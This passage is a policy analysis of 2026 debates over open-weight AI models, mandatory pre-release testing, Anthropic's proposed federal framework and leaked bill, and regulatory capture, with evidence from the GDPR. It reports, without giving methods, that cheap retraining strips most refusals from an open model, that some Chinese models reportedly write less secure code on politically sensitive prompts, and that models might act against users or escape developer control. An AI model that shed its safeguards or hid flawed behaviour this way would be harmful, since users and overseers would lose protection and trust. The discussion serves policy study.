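Amodei replied to the letter on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called such models a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the people likely to misuse them are rarely legitimate American businesses.

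He also proposed that the United States stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on smuggling, and deter industrial-scale distillation. He called for mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would assess how useful the model is for hacking and biological attacks and look for signs that it might act against its users' intentions.

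Amodei also rejected the letter's central security claim. He thought it "at least as likely" that wide access would help attackers more than defenders. In biology, for example, he argued that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to organise even if all went well, as the American Covid vaccine programme showed.

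Provos offers some evidence against the biological worry. In an eight-week randomised trial with 153 novices, 5.2% of those who could use frontier models completed the core laboratory work, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, though the models helped people get further on some intermediate steps. Provos also asked GLM 5.1 to design yeast that makes caffeine, a harmless task that Anthropic's model refused to discuss. GLM 5.1 identified real obstacles, but it set a production target more than 100,000 times the highest published level and mixed established methods with invented ones without distinguishing them.

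The trial used models from mid-2025, so it shows little about what people could do with those of late 2026. It also doesn't address Amodei's main point, that defenders could not respond in time if a model ever did give reliable help. Provos would put the strictest controls on the physical steps, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. A government could do that and also test models.

In computer security, there is evidence that open-weight models help both defenders and attackers. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face, but the House committee also describes the breach of several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the early autumn. It cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Models can also find flaws much faster than most companies repair them, which favours attackers.

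Amodei wanted rigorous testing before release to settle who benefits from openness. Testing can measure what a model can do for a skilled attacker in a laboratory, but not how many defenders will install the model, how quickly they will fix the flaws it finds, or how many criminals could have used something else. Those facts depend on what happens after release, when nobody can withdraw the weights.

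### A test that weights cannot pass

A mandatory test could amount to a ban on publishing strong models, depending on what it measures. The House report illustrates the problem with figures for Zhipu's newest model. The model refused roughly 95% of the requests it was meant to refuse, but someone with an estimated $4,400 of computing could cut that to between 3% and 6%, according to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of the report by the news site Bot Mutiny.

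Suppose a regulator sends 1,000 dangerous requests to two equally capable models with the same safeguards, one closed and one open. A model fails if it answers more than 100 of them.

| Version tested | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 50 answers, passes | 50 answers, passes |
| After $4,400 of retraining | Customers can't retrain it this way | 940 to 970 answers, fails |

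A test of models as released would treat open and closed models alike but miss most of the danger from open ones. A test of what users can do with each model would catch that danger, but an open model with dangerous abilities would fail whatever safeguards its developer added. A serious test of this kind would effectively ban publishing such models, but it would not affect weaker open models.

Amodei did not accept that open models must fail. He mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that could make open models safer. If a developer could publish a model without dangerous skills, cheap retraining would have none to unlock, and the model could pass. It is unknown whether this will work for the strongest models. Alexander found the statement ambiguous because Amodei had praised only open models without dangerous capabilities, at a time when the industry expected open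 models to become capable of dangerous hacking within a year. If the September assessment of Zhipu's model is right, an open model reached that point in less than two months.

A ban of this sort can still be justified. The test would treat the two models differently because their risks differ, which is the logical part of the spillover claim. The stronger objection concerns enforcement. Provos points out that an American rule could cover Chinese models only by restricting who may distribute, host or sell them in the United States. Such restrictions are close to the policy Amodei called useless against misuse, and they would protect Anthropic from the same competitors.

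Amodei's solution was to make testing global. He thought China might agree to limited cooperation because it has no interest in AI-assisted biological weapons either. But if the United States required the test before China agreed, the burden would fall mainly on American companies that want to publish strong models, such as the start-ups Reflection and Poolside, while users abroad kept downloading the Chinese models Kimi and GLM.

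### Chips, subscriptions and cheap signatures

Almost everyone in the dispute had money at stake. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that she didn't believe what any of them were saying, though she granted that some of the concern was genuine. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open models. Two of its large customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are trying to depend less on it, so companies that host open models may become more important to Nvidia's business. Amodei's proposal to stop selling powerful chips to China would also reduce Nvidia's sales. Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" on its suppliers.

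Many other signatories, including Amazon, CoreWeave and Together AI, rent out computers or sell services built on models. Another signatory, DoorDash, was using Chinese models. The list also includes nonprofits such as Mozilla and EleutherAI, and Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. These three have less to gain financially, although openness is central to their work.

OpenAI's position changed the most. Two days before the letter, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who had opposed SB 1047 as an independent analyst, wrote that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism". An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that China's advances were "not an argument against openness". Forlini suggested that OpenAI, which had just had to work closely with officials before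 releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, feared a government that decides which models companies may offer.

The signatures of Google and OpenAI are only weak evidence against the claim that closed labs as a group wanted Washington to remove their open competitors, because signing required almost nothing of either company. The letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing weights, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* observed that both companies still depended on closed models as much as Anthropic did. A company could also sign in public and ask for restrictions in private. Anthropic, by contrast, faced a week of accusations for refusing to sign, which a company mainly concerned with appearances could have avoided by adding its name.

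Anthropic nevertheless had the most obvious interest in limits on K3, which competed with its products at less than a third of the price. Amodei said protecting American AI companies from competition had never been his goal. His public opposition to a ban makes it harder for Anthropic to lobby for one later, but it does not show how much the company would gain from the mandatory testing it supports.

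### What safety advocates want, according to Scott Alexander

Critics also make the charge against people who sell nothing. Some supporters of open weights suspect a loose group of safety advocates and effective altruists of organising the opposition. Alexander, who counts himself part of that group, writes that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral on open weights, and that he knows of none that make opposing them a central part of their activism. A few have proposed policies that would end open weights, but they present this as collateral damage.

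He is neutral himself, partly for tactical reasons. If the closed frontier stays about six months ahead, dangerous abilities will appear in closed models first, giving society some time to prepare. He expects criminals to use open models for hacking and governments to react, perhaps with bans, once the damage is large enough. Campaigning for a ban before then would use up the movement's goodwill and fail. He prefers to save that effort for the risk that an AI far more capable than humans might seize control, since acting after a first disaster of that kind could be too late.

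Alexander recognises that biological attacks are the hardest case for this reasoning. He takes comfort from the incompetence of most bioterrorists, noting that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He expects AI to make attacks slightly more deadly before it makes them vastly more so, which would give governments a warning. But such attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so a vastly deadlier attack might happen without a smaller one first.

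Alexander's account is one well-informed person's impression, and he admits that he doesn't follow the whole field. It counts against the idea that safety advocates use security as a cover for attacking open models, but it is less reassuring about the effects of their advocacy. He thinks advocates should support otherwise good policies that do "incidental damage" to open weights, and should admit the damage. The spillover claim predicts this damage whatever the motive, and intent would matter little to someone prevented from publishing a strong model.

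### The House chairmen's report

The letter seems to have worked at first. The White House backed away from sanctions and trade bans for the time being after resistance from Silicon Valley, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The argument then moved to government purchasing. Semafor reported that Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to ban Chinese models for federal agencies and contractors while supporting open AI made in America.

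On 20 November Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation. One of their questions was whether American companies had to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). They concluded that the United States has no competitive open-weight model at the price and performance companies want. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model site over the preceding year, and the best American open model ranked tenth in a recent independent comparison, behind six Chinese models.

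The chairmen examined three companies. Airbnb used modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had built its main model on one from Moonshot, which became known only when an outside developer noticed. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, and the lack of payment makes this kind of use hard to track.

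The chairmen fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei, whose cheap network equipment spread across rural America before Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is only partly convincing. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one deeply embedded model could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. Beijing can't switch off a model that an American company already runs on its own computers. But it could restrict access to later versions, and has considered doing so, according to the report. Chinese developers have also begun to put conditions on large commercial users, as Moonshot did with K3.

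The security findings are more serious. Besides the assessment of the hacking ability of Zhipu's model, the report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. A buyer could easily miss such a flaw in ordinary testing. Some of the evidence came from interested parties. The committees consulted frontier developers, and one of them made the comparison with Mythos. NIST separately rated Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model to date at hacking.

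The report's twelve recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal systems, contract work and the most sensitive infrastructure (Smalley 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*; Bot Mutiny). They also include a national effort to build American open-weight models and a standard for recording where a model came from. Excluding cheap competitors would help closed American labs, at least in government work. But the chairmen also propose creating new open competitors to those labs, and their restrictions depend on a model's country of origin, so an American company could publish its weights and still sell to the government.

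## Anthropic's proposed federal law

Anthropic had already proposed a law requiring mandatory testing when Dario Amodei called for it in July 2026. In June, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, written mainly for the US government. A draft bill based on the framework leaked in October. In the earlier cases, officials and legislators drafted the rules and companies lobbied over them, but here a leading laboratory wrote the text itself. If incumbents are designing security rules to hold back competitors, the evidence should be easiest to find in this case.

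### Who would have to comply

The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. California's SB 53 sets its computing threshold ten times higher and has no spending test. Since training with 10^25 operations is cheap by the industry's standards, the revenue and spending tests would in practice decide which companies had to comply.

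The spending test covers well-funded labs with few sales, which California left out. Such labs can be targets for theft whether or not they have customers. But the test also covers newcomers before they have earned anything.

Suppose that adequate security costs $50 million a year, as in the invented example in the first section, and consider three imaginary companies.

| | Newcomer | Small lab | App maker |
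|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 5 × 10^25 operations | 2 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Yearly AI revenue | None | $30 million | $510 million |
| Yearly AI research spending | $1.2 billion | $90 million | $200 million |
| Subject to the framework? | Yes, because of its spending | No | Yes, because of its revenue |
| Security as a share of research spending | 4.2% | No duty | 25% |

The newcomer has raised several billion dollars to build a rival to Claude. Security would take about 4% of its research budget, compared with 0.5% for an incumbent that spends $10 billion. This disadvantage would probably not deter investors prepared to spend billions. The small lab has passed the computing threshold, but it could increase its research spending elevenfold before the framework applied to it.

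The app maker is in the worst position. It sells a popular product and trains a modest model of its own, perhaps to avoid paying a supplier such as Anthropic. Because either revenue or spending alone qualifies a company, it has the same duties as a laboratory with fifty times its research budget. The framework also doesn't specify whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's open model must count the computing used to train the original. If it must, the law would cover many more companies of this kind.

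The spending line creates a smaller problem for labs just below it. If a lab that spends $990 million a year spent another $20 million, it would take on $50 million in security costs. It might hold back for a year, which an incumbent far above the line would have no reason to do. The framework gives developers six months after the law passes to engage an outside evaluator, but no separate grace period for a company that crosses the line later. Congress could fix this by phasing in the duties as a company grows.

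### What the security rules require

A covered developer would need a security programme for everything involved in building its models, including the weights, the computers that train and run them, and the access it gives to partners. The programme would have to protect against outsiders and insiders and be "scaled to the consequences of compromise". The developer would describe the programme to the public in general terms and give a government agency the details on request.

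The developer would also have to conduct regular penetration tests, in which skilled people try to break in. The tests would cover the weights, the training systems, algorithmic secrets and the threat from the developer's own staff. The developer would tell the agency what kinds of weakness the testers had found and how far the repairs had progressed. It would have 15 days to report a theft of weights.

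The framework does not specify a RAND security level. A newcomer with a less dangerous model could therefore argue for cheaper protection, but it would have to guess what the agency considered adequate. The obvious standard would be the practices of the largest laboratories. SB 1047 had the same weakness.

The framework's penalties for poor security are light. It proposes fines for failing to carry out evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents, and it lists four violations that could lead to a ban on new releases. Neither list includes weak security by itself. A developer would be penalised mainly for misleading the agency about its defences or departing from its published plan. The security duty is therefore a fairly low barrier to entry, but it may also do little to stop a foreign intelligence agency.

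Two of the rules affect organisations outside the covered group. Outside evaluators, and anyone else given privileged access to a model they could misuse, would need security to match that access. A university group that tests a model with its safeguards removed might need defences much like the lab's, and if it couldn't afford them, there would be fewer evaluators to choose from. The framework does propose government money for new evaluators.

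The other rule would create channels for covered developers to report distillation to the agency and to each other. A developer could name a small lab outside the scheme in a report that the lab never sees. The framework offers no appeal to a company wrongly accused by a competitor. The labs' voluntary sharing already had this problem.

Nothing in the proposal would stop a developer from publishing its weights. Developers would have to report unauthorised copying of the weights, but not their own decision to release them. Once anyone can download a model, stealing a copy has no further consequences, so a security programme scaled to those consequences would have little left to protect. SB 53 and the European code state explicitly that the duty to secure weights ends with publication, and a federal law should too.

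### Evaluators and the power to block

The framework's other duties could cost a competitor much more. Every covered developer would publish a risk report at least every six months. It would also publish a detailed account of each new model that was more capable or less protected than the developer's earlier models. At least one independent evaluator would then see the unredacted report, test the developer's most capable models and publish a review.

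Anthropic acknowledges that a mature field of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet. If there are only a few good evaluators, the established labs are likely to have working relationships with them already. Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a hostile opinion piece, asks who would staff the evaluation bodies when nearly all the qualified people work for the companies concerned or for institutions those companies fund. The framework suggests licensing evaluators, rating them, paying them from a common industry fund and assigning the best ones to developers at random. Random assignment would help newcomers most, because no incumbent could monopolise the best evaluators.

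Anthropic also wants the government to be able to stop a dangerous model, and it offers several options for how this could work. The agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could seek fines or a ban on further releases until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict a model already in use. Possible checks on the agency include requiring it to go through a court and to treat equally capable models alike.

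A ban would cost the imaginary newcomer far more than security would. If the lab spends $1.2 billion a year, a six-month ban on its first product would cost it $600 million before it had earned anything. An incumbent under the same ban could keep selling its existing models. For the newcomer, a one-in-ten chance of such a ban would have an expected cost of $60 million, more than its yearly bill for security.

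The risk might also be higher for a newcomer, because some violations are procedural and a company preparing its first risk report is more likely to choose the wrong evaluator. The competition problem in Anthropic's plan therefore comes mainly from evaluation and blocking, and Congress could adopt the security duties without them.

### Provos and the permissioned frontier

The security engineer Niels Provos made the most detailed argument against the framework. He wrote in July that AI safety becomes a "competitive moat" when the law requires a company's existing safety apparatus as a condition for releasing a model. Anthropic already pays for safety teams, lawyers, evaluators and lobbyists. Its proposed law would make competitors pay for the same things, so an expense that had put Anthropic at a disadvantage would start to protect it. Evaluators, law firms and compliance companies would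 also gain, while customers would pay more if cheaper models arrived late or not at all.

Provos accepts that the thresholds spare small labs, but objects that the law would apply to a start-up once it becomes "a credible threat". The spending test could apply even before the start-up has sold anything. Anthropic also suggests that as training gets cheaper, a capability test may eventually have to supplement or replace the computing threshold. Provos concludes that the regulated area "expands by design".

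He also sees a commercial logic in Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026, which separated the precautions the company would take alone from stronger ones that it said needed the whole industry or the government. The framework would make the stronger precautions compulsory. Until then, Anthropic can keep building larger models without taking them.

Anthropic's statement on SB 53 supports part of this argument. When it endorsed the bill in 2025, Anthropic wrote that the law "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same pattern across US states, where the most demanding bills failed and those that became law mirrored existing industry practice. A former congressional staffer described this strategy to Wei and colleagues in 2024, before any of these laws existed.

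But Anthropic's endorsement also named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies with similar practices. These are its strongest competitors, so any barrier would mostly affect companies that have not yet reached the frontier. Those companies already have to spend enormous sums on computing, so an extra 4% or 5% for security would be a small barrier, though the possibility of a long ban could make it larger.

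Provos's argument about price is weaker. He says a release gate protects Anthropic's "premium margins", noting that a million tokens cost $1.40 as input and $4.40 as output on Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.2, less than a sixth of the price of Fable 5. Yet he also writes that the financial thresholds may leave out GLM and Kimi. If so, the law would do little to protect Anthropic from these cheaper competitors. The argument works only if Congress later adopts a capability test and enforces it against foreign models.

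Provos identifies a real dilemma. A law that sets different rules for two equally capable models because one comes from a richer company doesn't control the capability. But if the rules depend on capability alone, small companies lose their exemption, and a small lab that trains a very good model cheaply has to meet the full set of duties. A government that took the danger seriously would have good reasons to base the rules on capability alone. It could limit the damage to competition by paying for small developers' security and evaluations.

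### Sacks, Lonsdale and the oligopoly

The accusation of regulatory capture returned in August 2026, when David Sacks argued on a podcast he co-hosts that Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules that only it could easily meet. In later posts, he called the idea of a regulator "a DMV for AI", after the US offices that issue driving licences, and predicted that it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Fortune). He added that China would not impose the same delays on itself.

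The June framework has no such queue, because it doesn't require the government to approve a model before release. The agency could intervene only after one of the listed violations. Sacks's description better fits Amodei's July call for compulsory testing before release. A newcomer that had to wait three months for a test would be spending its investors' money, while an incumbent facing the same wait would still have sales.

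Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and help smaller ones. He pointed to the exemptions based on revenue and training costs. He also thought AI tended to concentrate economic power anyway, because of the computing it needs. He called the choice between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely "a false choice".

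The thresholds support his claim about small labs but are less favorable to mid-sized companies. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's annualized sales had reached $65 billion, so a company with less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue could face the same duties. Raising the revenue threshold to $5 billion would exempt companies like the hypothetical app maker, while the spending test would still cover the labs that train the most powerful models. Anthropic's support for this change would be better evidence of its intentions than Amodei's statements about them.

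Kahn doesn't think the accusation is a sufficient argument against regulation. He argues that restaurant chains find food-safety rules easier to follow than family restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. This is a fair point about regulation in general, but it applies less well to the AI frontier, which has only a handful of competitors, so losing one would matter much more.

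In September the investor Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, called what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing "very dangerous" and warned of "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy", according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*. He was objecting to people close to the two companies funding outside groups to campaign for stricter rules. Lonsdale owns a stake in Anthropic and said he was proud of it. He would profit if the rules protected Anthropic from competition, so his criticism is more credible than that of someone invested only in its competitors. But his firm, 8VC, invests in many other technology companies, and he didn't identify a provision that would shut anyone out.

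### The draft bill that leaked

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Most of the anger that followed came from people who wanted stricter regulation.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, set out the bill's main terms. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Evaluators would register with the department and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. They could take payment from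 the labs they examined if the amount didn't depend on the result.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

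The draft was weaker in several respects than Anthropic's own framework. In June the company had suggested licences for evaluators, while the October draft let them certify themselves. The June options also included a temporary emergency order that would lapse unless a court upheld it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduced the framework, had also called for powers to block models, and for those powers to go beyond "existing proposals in Congress". Four months later, critics complained that Anthropic's bill would give the government less power than the main proposal in Congress.

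Zvi Mowshowitz, who had supported SB 1047, thought the draft served Anthropic's interests in a different way from the one Sacks alleged. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that officials need to be able to take down a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He added that the government might be able to see inside a lab only through an evaluator the lab had chosen. He concluded that Anthropic appeared to have put its business interests first. Hashim saw the draft as an attempt by Anthropic to protect itself from an unpredictable administration that had already targeted it, presumably in the June order against Fable and Mythos.

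Sacks and Mowshowitz both accused Anthropic of self-interest, but their accounts imply nearly opposite bills. A company that wanted to use regulation against competitors would want strict evaluators and a regulator that could easily stop a release, and the draft provides neither. Its high burden of proof would protect Anthropic, but also newcomers and companies that publish weights. Mowshowitz's account therefore fits the draft much better, and it describes the kind of capture that most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared.

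The dispute over evaluators shows how hard it is to avoid both complaints. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI warned that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Such audits would be a low barrier to entry for newcomers. Strict licensing would make audits more useful, but also scarcer and more expensive, at least until more evaluators qualified.

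Hashim disliked most of the draft bill but praised its provisions on companies' security protocols, models that escape containment and automated AI research, which he thought improved on the competing bill in Congress. He attacked the provisions on evaluators, blocking and the override of state laws. The security rules were therefore not what angered safety advocates, and they gave Anthropic no obvious advantage.

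The blocking power covers a model's release, so Commerce could still ask a court to stop a developer from publishing open weights. It would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, which would be very difficult before anyone had downloaded the model. An order after publication would come too late to recall the copies. In practice, the draft would probably leave open-weight developers freer than a strict version of the June framework would.

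Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, objected to Anthropic drafting the law at all, writing that the company was "trying to write its own laws". Companies often draft bills for legislators, and Congress can change or ignore them. But this draft is direct evidence that an incumbent tried to shape the rules. Such evidence was missing or weak in most of the earlier cases. Whether the attempt amounts to regulatory capture depends on what Congress does with the draft.

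### Anthropic's reply

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reported that an Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as containing "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". In a longer answer, which Mowshowitz reproduced, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, wrote that a few congressional offices had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted.

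He conceded most on state laws, saying Anthropic would rewrite that section to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress would be reluctant to pass any AI law that didn't also limit the states. He also agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds, which came from California's law.

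Cimino argued that a power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse". He compared the bill's procedure to those that let courts act quickly against urgent workplace or chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, for which weighing costs against benefits makes sense. Cimino also wrote that the bill would leave the government's national security powers and export controls in place. The June order that shut off Fable and Mythos was an export control, so by his account the bill wouldn't have prevented it. That counts somewhat against the theory that Anthropic wrote the bill to protect itself from the administration, though the company might have hoped that a formal procedure would make such orders less likely.

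### The Obernolte–Trahan bill

The competing proposal came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, and in July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of it. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a section-by-section reading on the forum LessWrong, described the June draft as the best-drafted federal AI bill to date. LawAI agreed that it was the best attempt so far but thought Congress should not pass it as written. LawAI wanted the bill to override fewer state laws and give the federal government somewhat stronger powers.

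The table compares the two bills with Anthropic's framework, using Hashim's account for the FRONTIER Act.

| | June framework | Leaked October draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Required; licences and ratings suggested | Required; certify themselves | Required; standards or licensing |
| Blocking a model | Several options, including temporary emergency orders | Commerce must prove imminent danger in court | Easier than under the October draft |
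| State laws on frontier AI | Override only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Override; states also barred from suspending models over catastrophic risk | Override |
| Lab security | Programme, penetration tests, disclosure | Better than the FRONTIER Act | Weaker than the October draft |

Overriding state laws has mixed effects on competition. A single national rule would save every covered company the expense of complying with several state laws, which would help those with few lawyers most. It would also remove the states' power to adopt stricter rules. The October draft made this worse by denying the Commerce Department any future authority to set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only a new act of Congress could strengthen the rules.

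### Slowing down together

In September Amodei raised a different problem for competition by proposing to slow AI development. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* described three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly control the pace, and the United States would seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls. Amodei also wanted a US antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate. Sam Altman backed the idea and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

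The labs would need an antitrust waiver, or at least some legal assurance, because an agreement among competitors to produce less is a classic antitrust offence. Customers pay more when supply falls, whatever the reason for the agreement. Felstead (2026) had already warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. A waiver would remove that obstacle, but also a protection against the oligopoly that Lonsdale described.

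Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request "a ruse". An exemption is a different threat from the barriers to entry that critics usually have in mind. Even if newcomers could enter freely, the leading companies could use safety talks to agree on who releases what and when, leaving customers with less choice and a longer wait for better models. But a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, so some kind of coordination may be the only way to get a slowdown they would all privately prefer.

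There are alternatives to a broad waiver. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) argues that policymakers already have the tools to let labs work together to prevent a catastrophe without fear of antitrust liability. For example, a narrow exemption could let labs exchange test results and agree on a limit to the speed of training, but leave any discussion of prices or customers illegal. If government officials set the limit themselves, the companies would have much less to agree on privately.

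The effect on newcomers depends on who has to slow down. Suppose a challenger is six months behind the leaders and would otherwise keep pace with them. If only the leaders have to wait 90 days before using each new generation of models to build the next, the challenger catches up after two waits, which fits Amodei's promise to put smaller competitors at an advantage. If the challenger also has to wait when it reaches the same level, it stays six months behind, which would tend to keep the current leaders ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and doubted that the industry should police itself.

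Embedded evaluators also complicate lab security. RAND's plan depends on giving fewer people access to the most sensitive systems, and evaluators with employee-like access would add outsiders to that group. The same evaluation team would be a much larger share of the people who could steal something at a lab of fifty than at a company with thousands of staff. The June framework's rule that evaluators must have adequate security would help, but meeting it would cost money.

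### December 2026

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of the frontier. Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. By then, Anthropic had voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators. Axios reported in December that Sacks called the proposed law "regulatory capture" too.

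The outline would require much more than the bill that leaked in October. Cimino had said that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn the September ideas into legislation, so the outline and the bill may come from different stages of the same effort. Critics can reasonably answer that what a company shows legislators in private is better evidence of what it would accept than what its chief executive publishes.

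Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. If both houses don't pass the FRONTIER Act before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

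## Security and data rules in other industries

No AI security rule has been in force long enough to show how it affects competition. California's SB 53 is eleven months old, the European Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August, and Congress has passed no such rule. Rules in other industries have longer records. Economists have closely studied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect on 25 May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. It is only a partial match for lab security because it mainly governs what companies may do with personal data. The Pentagon's cybersecurity certificate for its suppliers is a closer match because it is meant to keep foreign spies from stealing secrets held by private companies. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the most demanding part of the programme that was then due,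 largely because of its cost to small firms.

### Websites and their vendors

Websites typically rely on other companies, called vendors, to sell advertising space, host videos and count visitors. Under the GDPR, each vendor that handles visitors' data adds legal risk, so websites had a reason to use fewer vendors. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied which vendors websites dropped. Just before the law took effect, their software opened the home pages of about 27,000 popular websites through a connection that made it look like a visitor in France, and recorded every vendor whose servers the browser contacted. They repeated the scan 13 times by early December.

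Within a week of the deadline, the average number of vendors per site had fallen from 14.5 to 12.4. To measure concentration, the team squared each vendor's percentage share of all the links between sites and vendors, then added up the squares. Ten equal vendors would score 1,000 and a monopoly 10,000. The score for all vendors together rose from 146 to 171. That is still very low, partly because it combines vendors that do different jobs, but the biggest vendors' share had grown.

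| Type of vendor | Vendors per site after 1 week | Vendors per site after 27 weeks | Concentration after 1 week | Concentration after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −14.4% | +0.3% | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | −24.1% | −6.3% | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | −9.7% | +5.0% | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Visitor statistics | −10.9% | −1.6% | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | −11.5% | −3.2% | +3.8% | −3.6% |

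The study has no control group. Websites outside Europe must also obey the law when they target Europeans, and some changed their practices for everybody, so the team could only compare each site with its own earlier vendor use. The short-run result is still convincing because three quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline, and the only kind of vendor that gained customers sold help with privacy compliance. The December figures are less reliable because vendor use had grown by about 6% in the year before the law, so a return to the old level may hide a lasting loss.

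Small vendors lost ground because their customers left. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Among vendors other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell. Johnson and colleagues can't tell whether websites kept Google because its product was better or because it seemed legally safer. If safety was part of the reason, small AI labs could lose customers the same way even if they paid nothing for compliance. Whatever the revenue threshold for exemption, a bank that has to answer for its suppliers' security might choose a lab with two hundred security engineers over an exempt start-up.

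The table does not establish that the harm wears off within months. European regulators fined nobody in this industry until December 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old vendors because they had learned that they would not be punished. Advertising, which regulators criticised most, was still more concentrated at the end of the year. A security rule with regular inspections might have a more lasting effect.

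### The missing apps

The most alarming estimate of the GDPR's effects comes from Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law made about a third of available apps disappear and cut the arrival of new ones by 47%. Their software often took several months to find a new app, so a simple count would have understated the number of new apps in the last few quarters. They corrected for this by comparing apps of the same age and counting only those found by that age.

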